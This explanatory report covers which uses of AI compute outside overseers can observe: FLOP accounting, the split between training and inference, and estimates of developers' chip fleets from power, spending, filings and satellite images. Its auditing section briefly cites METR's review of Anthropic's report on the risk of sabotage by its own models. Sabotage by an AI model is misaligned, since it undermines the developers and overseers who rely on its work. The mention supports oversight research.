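# Which AI compute uses outside overseers can observe, and how compute reporting can cover them

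## What AI compute is used for and what it means to observe it

Compute is the computation that specialised chips perform to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use the same stock of chips to train new models, produce training data, run models for their own staff and answer customers' requests. Governments became interested in compute because, for some years, the amount used to train a model was a fair guide to what the model could do. Ord (2025) recounts in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that legislators in the European Union and California based rules on this link, attaching duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

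Overseers can now infer less from the size of one training run about what a developer is doing with its chips. This is because developers now get better results by letting a model compute for longer on each task, and they can feed those results back into training. Outsiders can count the chips more easily than they can learn what the chips are computing and for what purpose. Epoch AI, a research group, had already estimated how many AI chips exist and who owns them, and with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) it began to estimate who uses them as well.

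### Chips, operations and tokens

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do many simple calculations at once. Several sit together in one computer, and fast networks link thousands of those computers into a cluster that can work on a single job. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) call any such job a workload in *Governing Through the Cloud*, a study of how companies that supply compute could help regulators. The amount of computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single multiplication or addition. Large totals are written as powers of ten, so 10^25 FLOP is ten trillion trillion operations.

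Nvidia's H100 is a common unit for comparing AI chips. It is rated at about 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with less precise 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses the 8-bit rating to convert fleets of different chips into H100-equivalents, so a chip with half the H100's 8-bit rating counts as half an H100.

Real workloads run well below the hardware's rated speed, and the share of that speed they achieve is called utilisation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 per cent for ordinary training. For reinforcement learning, a training method in which the model spends much of its time producing attempts at tasks, they assume 5 to 20 per cent in the main text and 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix. The spread in these assumptions suggests that outsiders know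 little about actual utilisation.

Someone who knows the hardware can get from chips to FLOP by multiplication. The formula in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the rated speed and U the utilisation. One of the worked examples is a small language model that took 370,000 hours of H100 time. At an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent, that comes to about 6.5×10^23 FLOP.

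The other route starts from the model. A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. In a forward pass, the model uses its parameters to predict the next token from the tokens it has been given. Inference means running a model to produce output without changing it, and needs only forward passes. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how a small change to each parameter would alter the error in the prediction. The training program then adjusts the parameters to reduce that error.

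*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of How To Scale Your Model, an online textbook by engineers from Google DeepMind, derives the cost of each. In the forward pass every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass needs two matrix multiplications of the same size, one to find the correction for a layer's own parameters and another to carry the error signal back to the layer before it. That makes 4 more. For a model with P parameters, two approximations follow:

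- training on D tokens takes about 6 × P × D FLOP;
- generating T tokens takes about 2 × P × T FLOP.

The European Commission applies the first of these to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens and arrives at 7.5×10^22 FLOP.

Both formulas are rules of thumb, and they are inaccurate in some known cases. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, so P has to count only the active ones. Long texts take extra compute because the model also compares tokens with one another. *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that, for a model of a typical large width, this comparison takes as much compute as everything else once a training text reaches about 64,000 tokens. A developer who freezes most of a model and trains a small part saves nearly a third of the computation. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model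 Diffing* (2026), a technical paper on comparing models, assumes that half of the backward pass's compute scales with the whole model and half only with the parameters being trained. The second formula also leaves out the forward passes a model makes to read a prompt before it writes anything, and this omission can be large when prompts are long and answers are short.

### Five uses

Pre-training is the long training run in which a model learns to predict text from trillions of tokens. Later stages, such as fine-tuning on a smaller data set, also change the model's parameters. All these stages need backward passes, and together they form the category "pre-training and other parameter updates".

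Developers also run models to produce training data. Ord calls this inference-during-training, as opposed to inference-at-deployment, which is the compute used to serve requests. For example, a developer might have a strong model write many proofs and programs, test them, and add the best to the next model's training data. Reinforcement learning works on a shorter cycle. The model makes many attempts at a task, known as rollouts, a grader scores them, and an update to the model's parameters makes the better attempts more likely. The rollouts are inference but the updates are not, so a single job alternates between the two kinds of compute.

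Experiments are a separate and large use of AI compute. Before a final training run, a company tries out ideas at smaller scales and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu found that final training runs made up a minority of research and development compute spending at all three companies they examined. Tests of a finished model's abilities also count as experiments, since they produce knowledge rather than a changed model.

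The remaining compute runs inference for people and programs that use the output directly. Internal use is inference by the developer's own staff, or by AI agents working for them, for any purpose other than producing training data, such as writing code, analysing results or monitoring a training run. External use is inference for anyone outside the company, including customers.

Other writers classify compute uses differently. Heim and colleagues classify them by stage in a model's life, from design through training and enhancement to deployment, with no separate category for a developer's own use of the model. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes statistics that AI companies could report, has seven categories, including three for stages of training, one for evaluation, and separate ones for internal inference and external deployment.

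The definition of internal use is the most contested. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines an internally deployed model as one that does "privileged tasks" inside the developer, including generating training data. It argues against limiting the definition to systems available only to the developer, which would leave out a public model that the company's own engineers use all day. The same batch of synthetic data can therefore be classified as inference during training in one report and internal deployment in another, and a reader who adds up both would count it twice. No definition removes the problem of timing, because a developer can decide months later to train on the transcripts of its engineers' coding sessions.

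### A year's compute at an invented developer

A hypothetical company illustrates how AI compute might be divided among different uses. For simplicity, it uses a single model with 100 billion active parameters for all its work over a year. The company pre-trains the model on 15 trillion tokens. It then generates 10 trillion synthetic tokens and trains the model on the best tenth. Each day, its staff and agents use 100 billion tokens and its customers use 1 trillion.

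| Use | Arithmetic | FLOP in the year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^11 × 1.5×10^13 | 9×10^24 | 9% |
| Generating synthetic data | 2 × 10^11 × 10^13 | 2×10^24 | 2% |
| Training on the best tenth | 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 | 6×10^23 | 0.6% |
| Experiments | assumed total | 10^25 | 10% |
| Internal use | 2 × 10^11 × 10^11 × 365 | 7.3×10^24 | 7% |
| External use | 2 × 10^11 × 10^12 × 365 | 7.3×10^25 | 72% |
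| Total | | about 1.02×10^26 | |

The experiments row has no formula because experiments consist of many runs of different sizes. The other rows are calculated from the two approximations, using illustrative token counts rather than any real company's. Unlike in the table, a company can spend more on research and development compute than on inference. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on the former and $2.7 billion on the latter in 2025.

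A training pipeline's compute can include a lot of inference that is easy to overlook, such as generating synthetic data. Training on the trillion tokens selected takes 6×10^23 FLOP, but generating the ten trillion they were selected from takes more than three times as much. Together, the two steps raise the model's total compute from 9×10^24 to 1.16×10^25 FLOP, above the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act.

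The chip time a workload needs depends on utilisation as well as FLOP. If pre-training reaches 30 per cent utilisation, it needs about 3,900 H100s for ninety days. If serving customers reaches only 10 per cent, it needs about 23,400 H100s all year. Serving customers then takes eight times as many FLOP as pre-training, but about twenty-four times as much chip time. An estimate based on the company's floor space or electricity bill would be closer to the second ratio.

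### Four locations

Where a workload runs determines who besides the developer keeps a record of it. If it runs in the developer's own data centre, there may be no one else who does. Google DeepMind, for example, gets its compute from its parent company. Heim and colleagues want rules for compute suppliers to cover such firms too, so that a developer cannot avoid the rules by calling its usage internal.

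According to Epoch AI, cloud partners own virtually all of the capacity used by two of the largest developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. When a developer rents a cluster, the cloud provider also knows how many chips the developer has and for how long, and it usually measures their power draw and network traffic. It does not normally look at the developer's code or data.

The third arrangement is resale. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's models through their own cloud services, where the cloud company runs the model and receives the requests. It is not settled whether this compute should count as the developer's or the cloud company's. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic pays for the chips and books all of the revenue, whereas OpenAI, before 2026, did not pay for the chips that Microsoft used to resell its models and booked a fifth of the revenue. In either case, the developer may be unable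 to move those chips to research, which is a reason to exclude them when estimating what it could train.

Finally, users can run a model on their own hardware if the developer has published its parameters. The developer, the company that operates the model and the person who uses it may then have no connection to one another. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, therefore treats these roles separately. It identifies models on users' own machines as a gap in coverage because most of the mechanisms it surveys work through a commercial provider. If the invented developer published its model, the table above would not include the tokens that outside users generated with it.

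Some uses can't move freely among these places. Large training runs benefit from having their chips in one data centre, while inference is much easier to spread across sites, as Ord points out. External use can occur in all four places.

### Four questions

Observing compute means answering one or more of four questions: how much hardware exists, who is using it, what kind of computation it runs, and for what purpose. Each question is harder to answer than the one before it, and an overseer who can answer one well may still be unable to answer the next.

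Suppose that an outsider has learned only the invented developer's total of about 1.02×10^26 FLOP. Heim and colleagues call this sort of estimate compute accounting. The total sets an upper limit on the size of any single workload, which is useful when the limit is low, but this one is high. The total is consistent with the ledger above, but also with a single training run eleven times the size of the real one and no customers. Knowing who uses the chips would rule out some of these possibilities, provided that the outsider did not mistake the chips' owner for their user.

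Workload classification, the same authors' term for working out what type of job a cluster is running, further narrows down what the cluster is being used for. Training and inference leave different physical traces. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were new to their classifier. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference are becoming more alike in how they compute, and that a boundary drawn between them may stop being reliable.

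Even a perfect classifier could not answer the fourth question. Applied to the invented developer, it would set aside the 9.6×10^24 FLOP of pre-training and synthetic-data training, split the experiments somehow, and label the remaining 8.23×10^25 FLOP as inference. That inference includes generating synthetic data for the next model, running the engineers' coding agents and responding to customers' chats. All three can consist of the same forward passes through the same parameters on the same type of chip. They differ in who asked for the output and where it went, which a power meter does not record.

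Developers themselves may not have a breakdown of their compute by activity. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, they probably track compute closely for budgeting and planning, and the main difficulty is sorting it by activity. The paper suggests using one program to tag each job on a cluster and another to sort the logs of internal agents and chats.

What observers can learn also depends on their position. The public has company announcements, financial filings and inferences from buildings and products. A cloud provider has usage meters and invoices, but only for its own machines. A regulator can demand a report, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators have no reliable independent way to find out what internal systems exist or how a company uses them, because internal deployment lacks the observable signals that external deployment produces.

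An auditor with access to a company's records is better placed to trace where the tokens go. Charnock and colleagues propose disclosure that reflects this difference in access, with summaries for the public and the sensitive detail for regulators and trusted third parties. They cite METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models as an example to follow. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and for the review Anthropic shared internal documents and answered METR's questions in writing and in conversation.

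## What outsiders can estimate from power, chips and accounts

Outsiders can roughly estimate how many chips a company uses from figures on electricity capacity, chip sales and cloud bills, which appear in public documents or in private ones that reach journalists. Epoch AI uses these figures to estimate the capacity of five developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI division, formerly a separate company called xAI). The estimates cover the chips that are installed and available to each developer, but not how heavily those chips are used.

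### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the easiest of the five to estimate because it is the only one that has published its total capacity over time as electrical power. It reported 0.2 gigawatts (GW) for the end of 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and 1.9 GW for 2025. Epoch AI converts the 2025 figure into a chip count in three steps.

The first step is to correct the figure. OpenAI appears to have rounded to the nearest 0.1 GW, so the true value could be 50 megawatts (MW) higher or lower. A larger uncertainty is whether the figure covers only the computers or the whole data centre, including cooling. Total power is typically 1.1 to 1.7 times what the computers draw. Epoch AI puts a 90 per cent chance on OpenAI having meant the computers alone, partly because the other reading would give only a little over a million H100-equivalents, which it finds surprisingly low. That argument is sensible, but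 it means that Epoch AI's prior view of the answer has influenced the estimate. With a further allowance for errors in OpenAI's own count, the corrected figure is 1,950 MW, with a 90 per cent interval of 1,441 to 2,291.

Next, Epoch AI estimates which chips the power is running. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips and rents them on long contracts, so they stay in its fleet for years. Epoch AI therefore assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year resembles the mix Nvidia had sold half a quarter to two quarters earlier, which allows time for installation. It divides the added power among the types of chip in proportion to the number sold multiplied by the power each chip needs. If Nvidia had sold equal numbers of a 1,500-watt chip and a 1,000-watt chip, then 100 MW of new capacity would be 60 MW of the first and 40 MW of the second.

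The last step converts each type of chip to H100-equivalents. An H100, together with its share of the surrounding equipment, draws about 1,453 watts. A GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s. A megawatt therefore supports about 690 H100s, or enough GB200s to equal about 1,210 H100s. A 1.9 GW fleet would come to 1.3 million H100-equivalents if it contained only H100s, and 2.3 million if it contained only GB200s. Epoch AI estimates 1.74 million for the mixture it considers likely, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

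A separate model estimates OpenAI's compute from its spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI uses the growth between the two totals to estimate the rate of spending at the end of 2025, then divides that rate by the hourly price of renting a chip. The result is 1.64 million H100-equivalents, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. Its agreement with the power-based estimate is good evidence that the conversions are about right, but weaker evidence about the inputs, since the power and spending figures probably both come from OpenAI. The two models agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending model gives 506,000 H100-equivalents and the power model gives 384,000.

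As with the invented developer, the total is too high to give a useful upper bound on the size of any single training run. Even at a tenth of their rated 8-bit speed, 1.74 million H100-equivalents would perform about 1.1×10^28 FLOP in a year, roughly a thousand times the EU's threshold.

### A rival's estimate of Anthropic

Anthropic has published no comparable series. The main figure for its capacity, 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. OpenAI had a stake in how its rival compared, and Epoch AI uses a wider error range for this figure, 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

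The chip mix is also harder to establish, because Anthropic uses Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2. Epoch AI assumes that Trainium2 accounts for about half of the power and provides 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt, against 977 for the rest. It estimates a total of 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with an interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million. Raising Trainium2's share from 20 to 80 per cent lowers the estimate by only 15 per cent, so most of the uncertainty comes from the memo's power figure.

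The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is larger when measured by spending than by power. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, 42 per cent of OpenAI's, whereas the memo puts Anthropic's power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests several explanations: Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, it may pay less for Trainium chips and TPUs, its chips may do less computation per watt, or the two figures may follow different accounting methods.

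Estimates of data centre capacity suggest that the memo's figure is closer to the truth for the end of the year, despite its origin. If Anthropic had 42 per cent as many chips as OpenAI, matching the ratio of their bills, it would have had about 730,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Project Rainier, the Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic, held 470,000, and that a Mississippi site Anthropic probably also uses held another 200,000. That would leave only about 60,000 for the Nvidia chips and TPUs that Anthropic is known to rent in large numbers.

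### Developers inside larger companies

Google and Meta own their chips, and analysts can estimate how many they have from chip makers' sales. But both companies also use these chips for other business. Google rents chips to outside customers, and both run large recommendation systems that choose advertisements and content.

Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 4.98 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. It reduces this to 3.42 million in operation, since chips can sit unused for months after they are sold. (In early 2025, overheating racks delayed the installation of many GB200s after delivery.) Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud. Most business use of DeepMind's Gemini models falls in this half, so Epoch AI assigns 35 per cent of it to DeepMind, along with 57 per cent of the other half. This gives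 DeepMind an estimated 1.58 million H100-equivalents.

Those two percentages are largely guesses, and the 90 per cent interval runs from 1.01 to 2.55 million. Even the 50–50 split is unclear, because Google did not specify whether it was dividing power, money or computing capacity. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training takes 40 per cent of all Google's compute, which is hard to reconcile with that split. Training falls in the half outside Google Cloud, so only 10 per cent of the total would be left for the consumer versions of Gemini and all of Google's other AI work.

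For Meta, Epoch AI assigns between 33 and 80 per cent of the operating chips to Meta Superintelligence Labs and describes this range as "vibe-sy". Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but this is compatible with a large majority of its AI chips going to either recommendation systems or the labs, because capital spending includes much besides AI chips. In Epoch AI's example, AI takes 70 per cent of the spending and the core business 51 per cent. If all the non-AI spending belongs to the core business, recommendation systems get only 21 of the 70 points, or 30 per cent of the spending on AI.

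The best guess in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) is that these five developers together had less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. This holds whether chips take one quarter to install, which puts the world total at about 16 million H100-equivalents, or two, which puts it at about 12 million. An overseer with perfect reports from all five would still not know how most of the world's AI compute was being used.

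### Satellite images and permits

Satellite images show a large data centre's cooling equipment, electrical substations and new halls, which analysts can use to estimate how much power the site can handle and when it started running. Epoch AI's estimate for SpaceXAI relies on such images for the end of 2025, because SpaceX reported 1.0 GW of capacity for 31 March 2026 but gave no figure for the earlier date. Epoch AI's satellite-based model indicates that Colossus 2, one of the company's sites near Memphis, still had only its first 110,000 chips in January 2026. Partly for this reason, the interval for SpaceXAI, 587,000 to 787,000 H100-equivalents, is much narrower than the one for DeepMind.

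SpaceX had also published chip counts, and estimates from images are less precise without them. Epoch AI combined satellite analysis with an outside estimate to study a Microsoft cluster in Goodyear, Arizona, that OpenAI used for training, but could only narrow the count to between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s.

Analysts can learn more about future capacity from permits. Applications to build a data centre or install generators often state the planned capacity and are public in many places. A permit limits what a company may build at a site, but the chips can arrive years later or not at all.

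Neither kind of evidence shows who is using the compute. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the older SpaceX site, and part of Colossus 2. The deal moved about 280,000 H100-equivalents from one developer to another, but the buildings could have looked the same from above before and after. Outsiders know about the change because the companies announced it.

### Dividing the total by purpose

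Outsiders can't tell a training run from a chat service by looking at power, chips or buildings. The public evidence that separates the two comes mostly from financial accounts, because companies treat research and serving customers as different kinds of cost.

The most detailed estimate covers OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. Epoch AI based it on documents that OpenAI had shown to investors and that journalists later saw. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute amortised over "multiple years", meaning that OpenAI spread the cost over several years' accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research compute bought in 2024 worth $2 billion, whereas three years would make it $3 billion. Epoch AI then combined research and training, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how it distinguishes them, and got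 about $5 billion for research and development and about $2 billion for inference. The documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

To find out how much of the $5 billion went on final training runs, Epoch AI estimated the cost of each released model. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The low values give a cost of $130 million, and the high values give nearly $1.2 billion. Epoch AI had even less information about the o-series, OpenAI's first reasoning models, and assumed that training them took between 1 and 30 per cent of the compute of the models they were built on. Reinforcement learning was central to that training, so this thirtyfold uncertainty applies to much of the inference during training that an overseer might want to measure.

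The final training runs cost about $500 million, or 9.6 per cent of the research and development total. The other $4.5 billion went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released, but the split among them is unknown.

Research and development took about 70 per cent of OpenAI's compute in 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that it took only about half in 2025, with inference taking the other half. Applying the 2024 share to the 2025 compute bill of $16.3 billion would put research and development at more than $11 billion, while Epoch AI's estimate puts it closer to $8 billion. A ratio leaked one year is therefore a poor guide to how a company divides its compute the next, particularly when its sales are growing fast.

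Securities filings are more reliable than leaks, and some report research and development compute separately. When the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, they disclosed spending $141 million and $216 million on it, respectively, over roughly the preceding year. Because most of their models are public, Denain and Wu could also estimate that final training runs accounted for 22.6 per cent of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a guess about one video model, Hailuo 02, and falls to 12.2 per cent without the Hailuo family. Z.ai's figure covers only fees to outside suppliers and omits any research on the company's own machines.

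SpaceX's filing for its share sale also contains a split, but a less useful one. Spending on "infrastructure and cloud computing" rose by $1.44 billion in 2025 under research and development and by $412 million under cost of revenue, the heading for the costs of providing a product. The filing gives these increases without the starting levels. The figures also combine rented compute with the cost of running SpaceX's own data centres, and the company's AI segment includes the social network X.

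### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, appeared on 26 October, and Anthropic added third-quarter results on 2 November. The company's main compute figure is a single expense called "compute and infrastructure", which does not separate serving customers from research. This expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It was $9.863 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Sacra warns against calculating a gross margin from this expense because it includes more than the cost of answering customers' requests.

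A profit margin on serving customers would allow a rough split of compute spending between serving customers and everything else. Palazzolo's newsletter about the filing, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, highlights one such margin, but its use here depends on which costs it leaves out. If an 85 per cent margin meant that compute for customers cost 15 per cent of revenue, that would be about $2.4 billion of the $16.286 billion in first-half revenue, leaving $6.5 billion of compute and infrastructure spending for everything else. If the margin excluded some customers, such as those who pay nothing, the true cost of serving would be higher and the remainder smaller.

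The filing also shows that estimating chip numbers from spending can be unreliable. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that $5.0 billion of the quarter's compute, about half of its compute and infrastructure expense, came under short-term commitments that cost "significantly more" than its long-term ones. Prices can also differ widely between companies. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 chips, which Epoch AI counts as about 280,000 H100-equivalents. That is about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour, whereas Epoch AI assumes that Meta paid $1.20 to $1.50 on its long contracts in 2025. An analyst who applied Meta's prices to Google's bill would overestimate the number of chips at least threefold.

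Anthropic's commitments for future compute and infrastructure total about $895 billion, which gives some indication of the capacity it expects to have. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that about $214 billion of the total either depends on conditions, such as partners finding finance or facilities being ready, or can be cancelled before the arrangements take effect. About $70 billion falls due in the twelve months to September 2027.

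Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, want the US securities regulator to ask Anthropic for more disclosure. More than 40 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but Anthropic does not disclose what it pays each company or earns through each. Disclosing payments by supplier would also help outsiders estimate its chips, by indicating how much of the fleet is Trainium and how much is TPUs.

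Investors mainly need to know whether serving customers is profitable. Accounts that show this fully could still leave large gaps in what an overseer knows about compute use. For example, generating synthetic data, testing a failed idea and running a researcher's coding agent could all appear as research and development.

### How far each source goes

The table sets the evidence against the four questions.

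| Evidence | How much hardware? | Who uses it? | What kind of computation? | For what purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power disclosed by the developer | Within about 30 per cent for OpenAI | The developer | No | No |
| Chip sales | Good for a company's total | Weak at Google and Meta, which have other uses for chips | No | No |
| Reported cloud spending | Fair if prices are known | The company that pays | No | Only if the report divides the bill |
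| Satellite images and permits | Capacity and dates for each site | Only with other reports | No | No |
| Securities filings | Indirect, through spending | The company that pays | No | Research against serving, at some companies |

Outsiders cannot answer the third question from any source in the table. Spending on research and development is a poor proxy because it covers both training and inference. OpenAI spent roughly $8 billion on research and development compute in 2025, and inference during training could have accounted for a small fraction of that or more than half without changing any figure outsiders have seen.

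## Compute used to generate data and search for answers during training

Developers run models during training largely because good training text is scarce. According to Ord, the internet still holds about thirty times as much unused text as OpenAI used to pre-train GPT-4, but quality limits performance more than quantity does. Extra inference can help make up the shortage by producing better text than a model would write on its first attempt.

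### Generating many answers and keeping the best

A developer can have a model attempt a problem many times and keep only the answers that pass a check. This works best in mathematics and programming, where software can do the checking. For other subjects, Ord suggests having a model write many essays, edit them heavily, and assess them for originality, insight and accuracy.

The answers that fail the check still cost compute. Suppose that a model with P parameters generates k tokens for every token the developer keeps, and the developer wants D tokens of training data. Using the approximations of 2 FLOP per parameter for each token generated and 6 for each token trained on:

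- generating kD tokens takes about 2 × P × kD FLOP;
- training on the D tokens that remain takes about 6 × P × D FLOP.

Generation therefore takes k/3 times as much compute as training. The two are equal when the developer keeps one token in three. When it keeps one in ten, as the invented developer does with its synthetic data, generation takes 3.3 times as much compute as training. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), a paper on training models with hard problems, uses the same accounting for problems that need many attempts. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, finding the correct answer takes about 33 times as much compute as training on it once.

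The ratio changes if the models differ in size or the developer trains on the same data repeatedly. For a generator with G parameters and e passes over the data, it becomes (k/3) × (G/P) ÷ e. A developer that uses a large model to write data for a model a tenth its size, and trains on that data once, uses 3.3 times as much compute for generation as for training, even if it keeps every token.

### Searching a tree of moves

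A program can also explore where each step might lead before taking it. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero used this method, called tree search, throughout its training. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the program's single neural network, which takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of which player will win.

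The network can choose a move in one forward pass, but the program chooses better moves by searching. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position the program has not yet examined. The program runs the network on that position and uses the resulting estimate to update its evaluation of every move along the line. Later simulations favour moves to which the network assigns a high probability, that have led to good positions, or that the program has seldom tried. The program runs 1,600 simulations for each move, which takes about 1,600 forward passes, and then usually plays the move it has explored most often.

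### Reinforcement-learning rollouts

In reinforcement learning for language models, the model typically generates a group of attempts, called rollouts, at each problem, and the update favours those that scored better than the rest of their group. The update also changes the model, so the earlier rollouts no longer show how it behaves and the developer has to generate new ones. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with pre-training, where the data stays fixed.

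Inference appears to use a modest share of the compute in a simple count. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2 FLOP per parameter per token for generating a rollout and 6 for the update. It adds 2 more for a reference model, usually a frozen earlier copy that keeps the trained model from drifting too far. Inference is therefore 40% of the total, or 25% for methods without a reference model.

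This count assumes that the developer trains on every token the model generates, which is often untrue. If all the attempts in a group receive the same score, there is nothing to learn from comparing them, and many training programs discard the group. *Divergent Paths* (2026) counted the tokens read and written by an agent with 8.19 billion parameters that was trained this way. Generation took 89 per cent of the FLOP and updates 11 per cent. By the k/3 ratio, the model processed about 24 tokens for every token it trained on.

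Processing input can be a large part of an agent's compute use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developer Reflection trained Beam, a model for coding and other long tasks. At each turn of a task, the model received the whole history so far. The system reused stored calculations for more than 94 per cent of this input, but for much of the run the model still processed more new input tokens than it generated. A compute estimate based only on generated tokens would have missed this processing.

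### Filtering and rewriting existing data

Developers can also use models to improve text that people have written. For example, a developer might have a model score every document in a collection, then discard the worst. Scoring a document takes one forward pass over its tokens, so the k/3 ratio applies again, with k as the number of tokens read for each token kept. If the filter kept a tenth of the text and was as large as the model being trained, it would use 3.3 times as much compute as training. A filter with a hundredth of the parameters would use only about 3 per cent as much compute as training, so a developer with trillions of tokens to sort has good reason to use a small one.

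To rewrite a document, a model has to read the old version and write a new one. If the two versions are equally long, this takes 4 FLOP per parameter for each new token, two-thirds of the compute needed to train a model of the same size on that token.

Developers filter problems as well as documents. In *sGPO* (2026), a model makes eight attempts at each candidate problem before reinforcement learning begins, and the results help determine which problems it trains on. The model would learn little from a problem it always solves.

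### Repeated rounds in AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero's training alternated between two steps, a process Ord calls iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification uses extra inference to search for moves, which makes the program stronger than its network alone. Distillation trains the network to predict what the amplified program did, so that it needs less inference to play equally well. The next round of search then uses the improved network.

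The network began with random parameters. In each round, the best version so far played 25,000 games against itself, with 1,600 simulations per move. Meanwhile, a training process adjusted the network to predict the search's preferred moves and the eventual winner, using positions from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 updates, the newest version played 400 games against the current best and replaced it after winning more than 55 per cent of them.

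*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes the improvement in each round as small, but the longer of the two training runs had about 1,160 rounds, producing 29 million games over 40 days. At the end, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when its network played alone. Elo is a scale of playing strength on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had a rating of 3,739 with search.

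The program scored 2,130 points higher than its network, which shows that distillation captured only part of what search added. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier essay by Ord, says progress ended at the distillation step because the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the search.

Nearly all of AlphaGo Zero's training compute went into playing games. Its network was updated 3.1 million times on 2,048 positions each, or 6.3 billion positions in total. If an average game lasted 200 moves, self-play covered 5.8 billion positions, with about 1,600 forward passes for each. Training on a position takes about as much compute as three forward passes, so self-play took nearly 500 times as much compute as the updates, and an overseer who counted only the updates would have missed nearly all the compute. For AlphaZero, a successor that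 also learned chess and shogi, DeepMind used 5,000 chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the networks.

### Repeated rounds in language models

Ord has proposed a similar process for language models. A model would reason at length about many problems, and the developer would train a new model to give the same answers immediately. The new model would then reason at length about harder problems, and so on. If this worked, a company could make rapid progress using mostly inference, with relatively little compute spent on training.

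Ord doubts that it would. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord put the chance that the process would work as described at less than 50 per cent, perhaps 10 per cent, but gave something like it a substantial chance. The process might stall at the first round instead of the thousandth, need a larger model each time, or take too long. It might also work only where a computer can check the answers, as it can in Go. Ord's example of a task without such a check is writing a persuasive email to a regulator, since nobody can send 10,000 versions to find out which one works. Another of Ord's reasons for caution, in October 2025, was that no company had been seen to use the method successfully on language models.

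Reflection's Beam model kept improving as reinforcement learning continued, with no sign of a plateau, so generating attempts and learning from them can continue to help for several weeks. Reflection also distilled two specialist versions of the model into one, which scored higher than the coding specialist on five of six coding benchmarks. This shows that distillation can preserve skill. But because the specialists did not use more inference compute than the combined model in these tests, the result leaves open whether a model can learn to do quickly what it previously did only with long reasoning.

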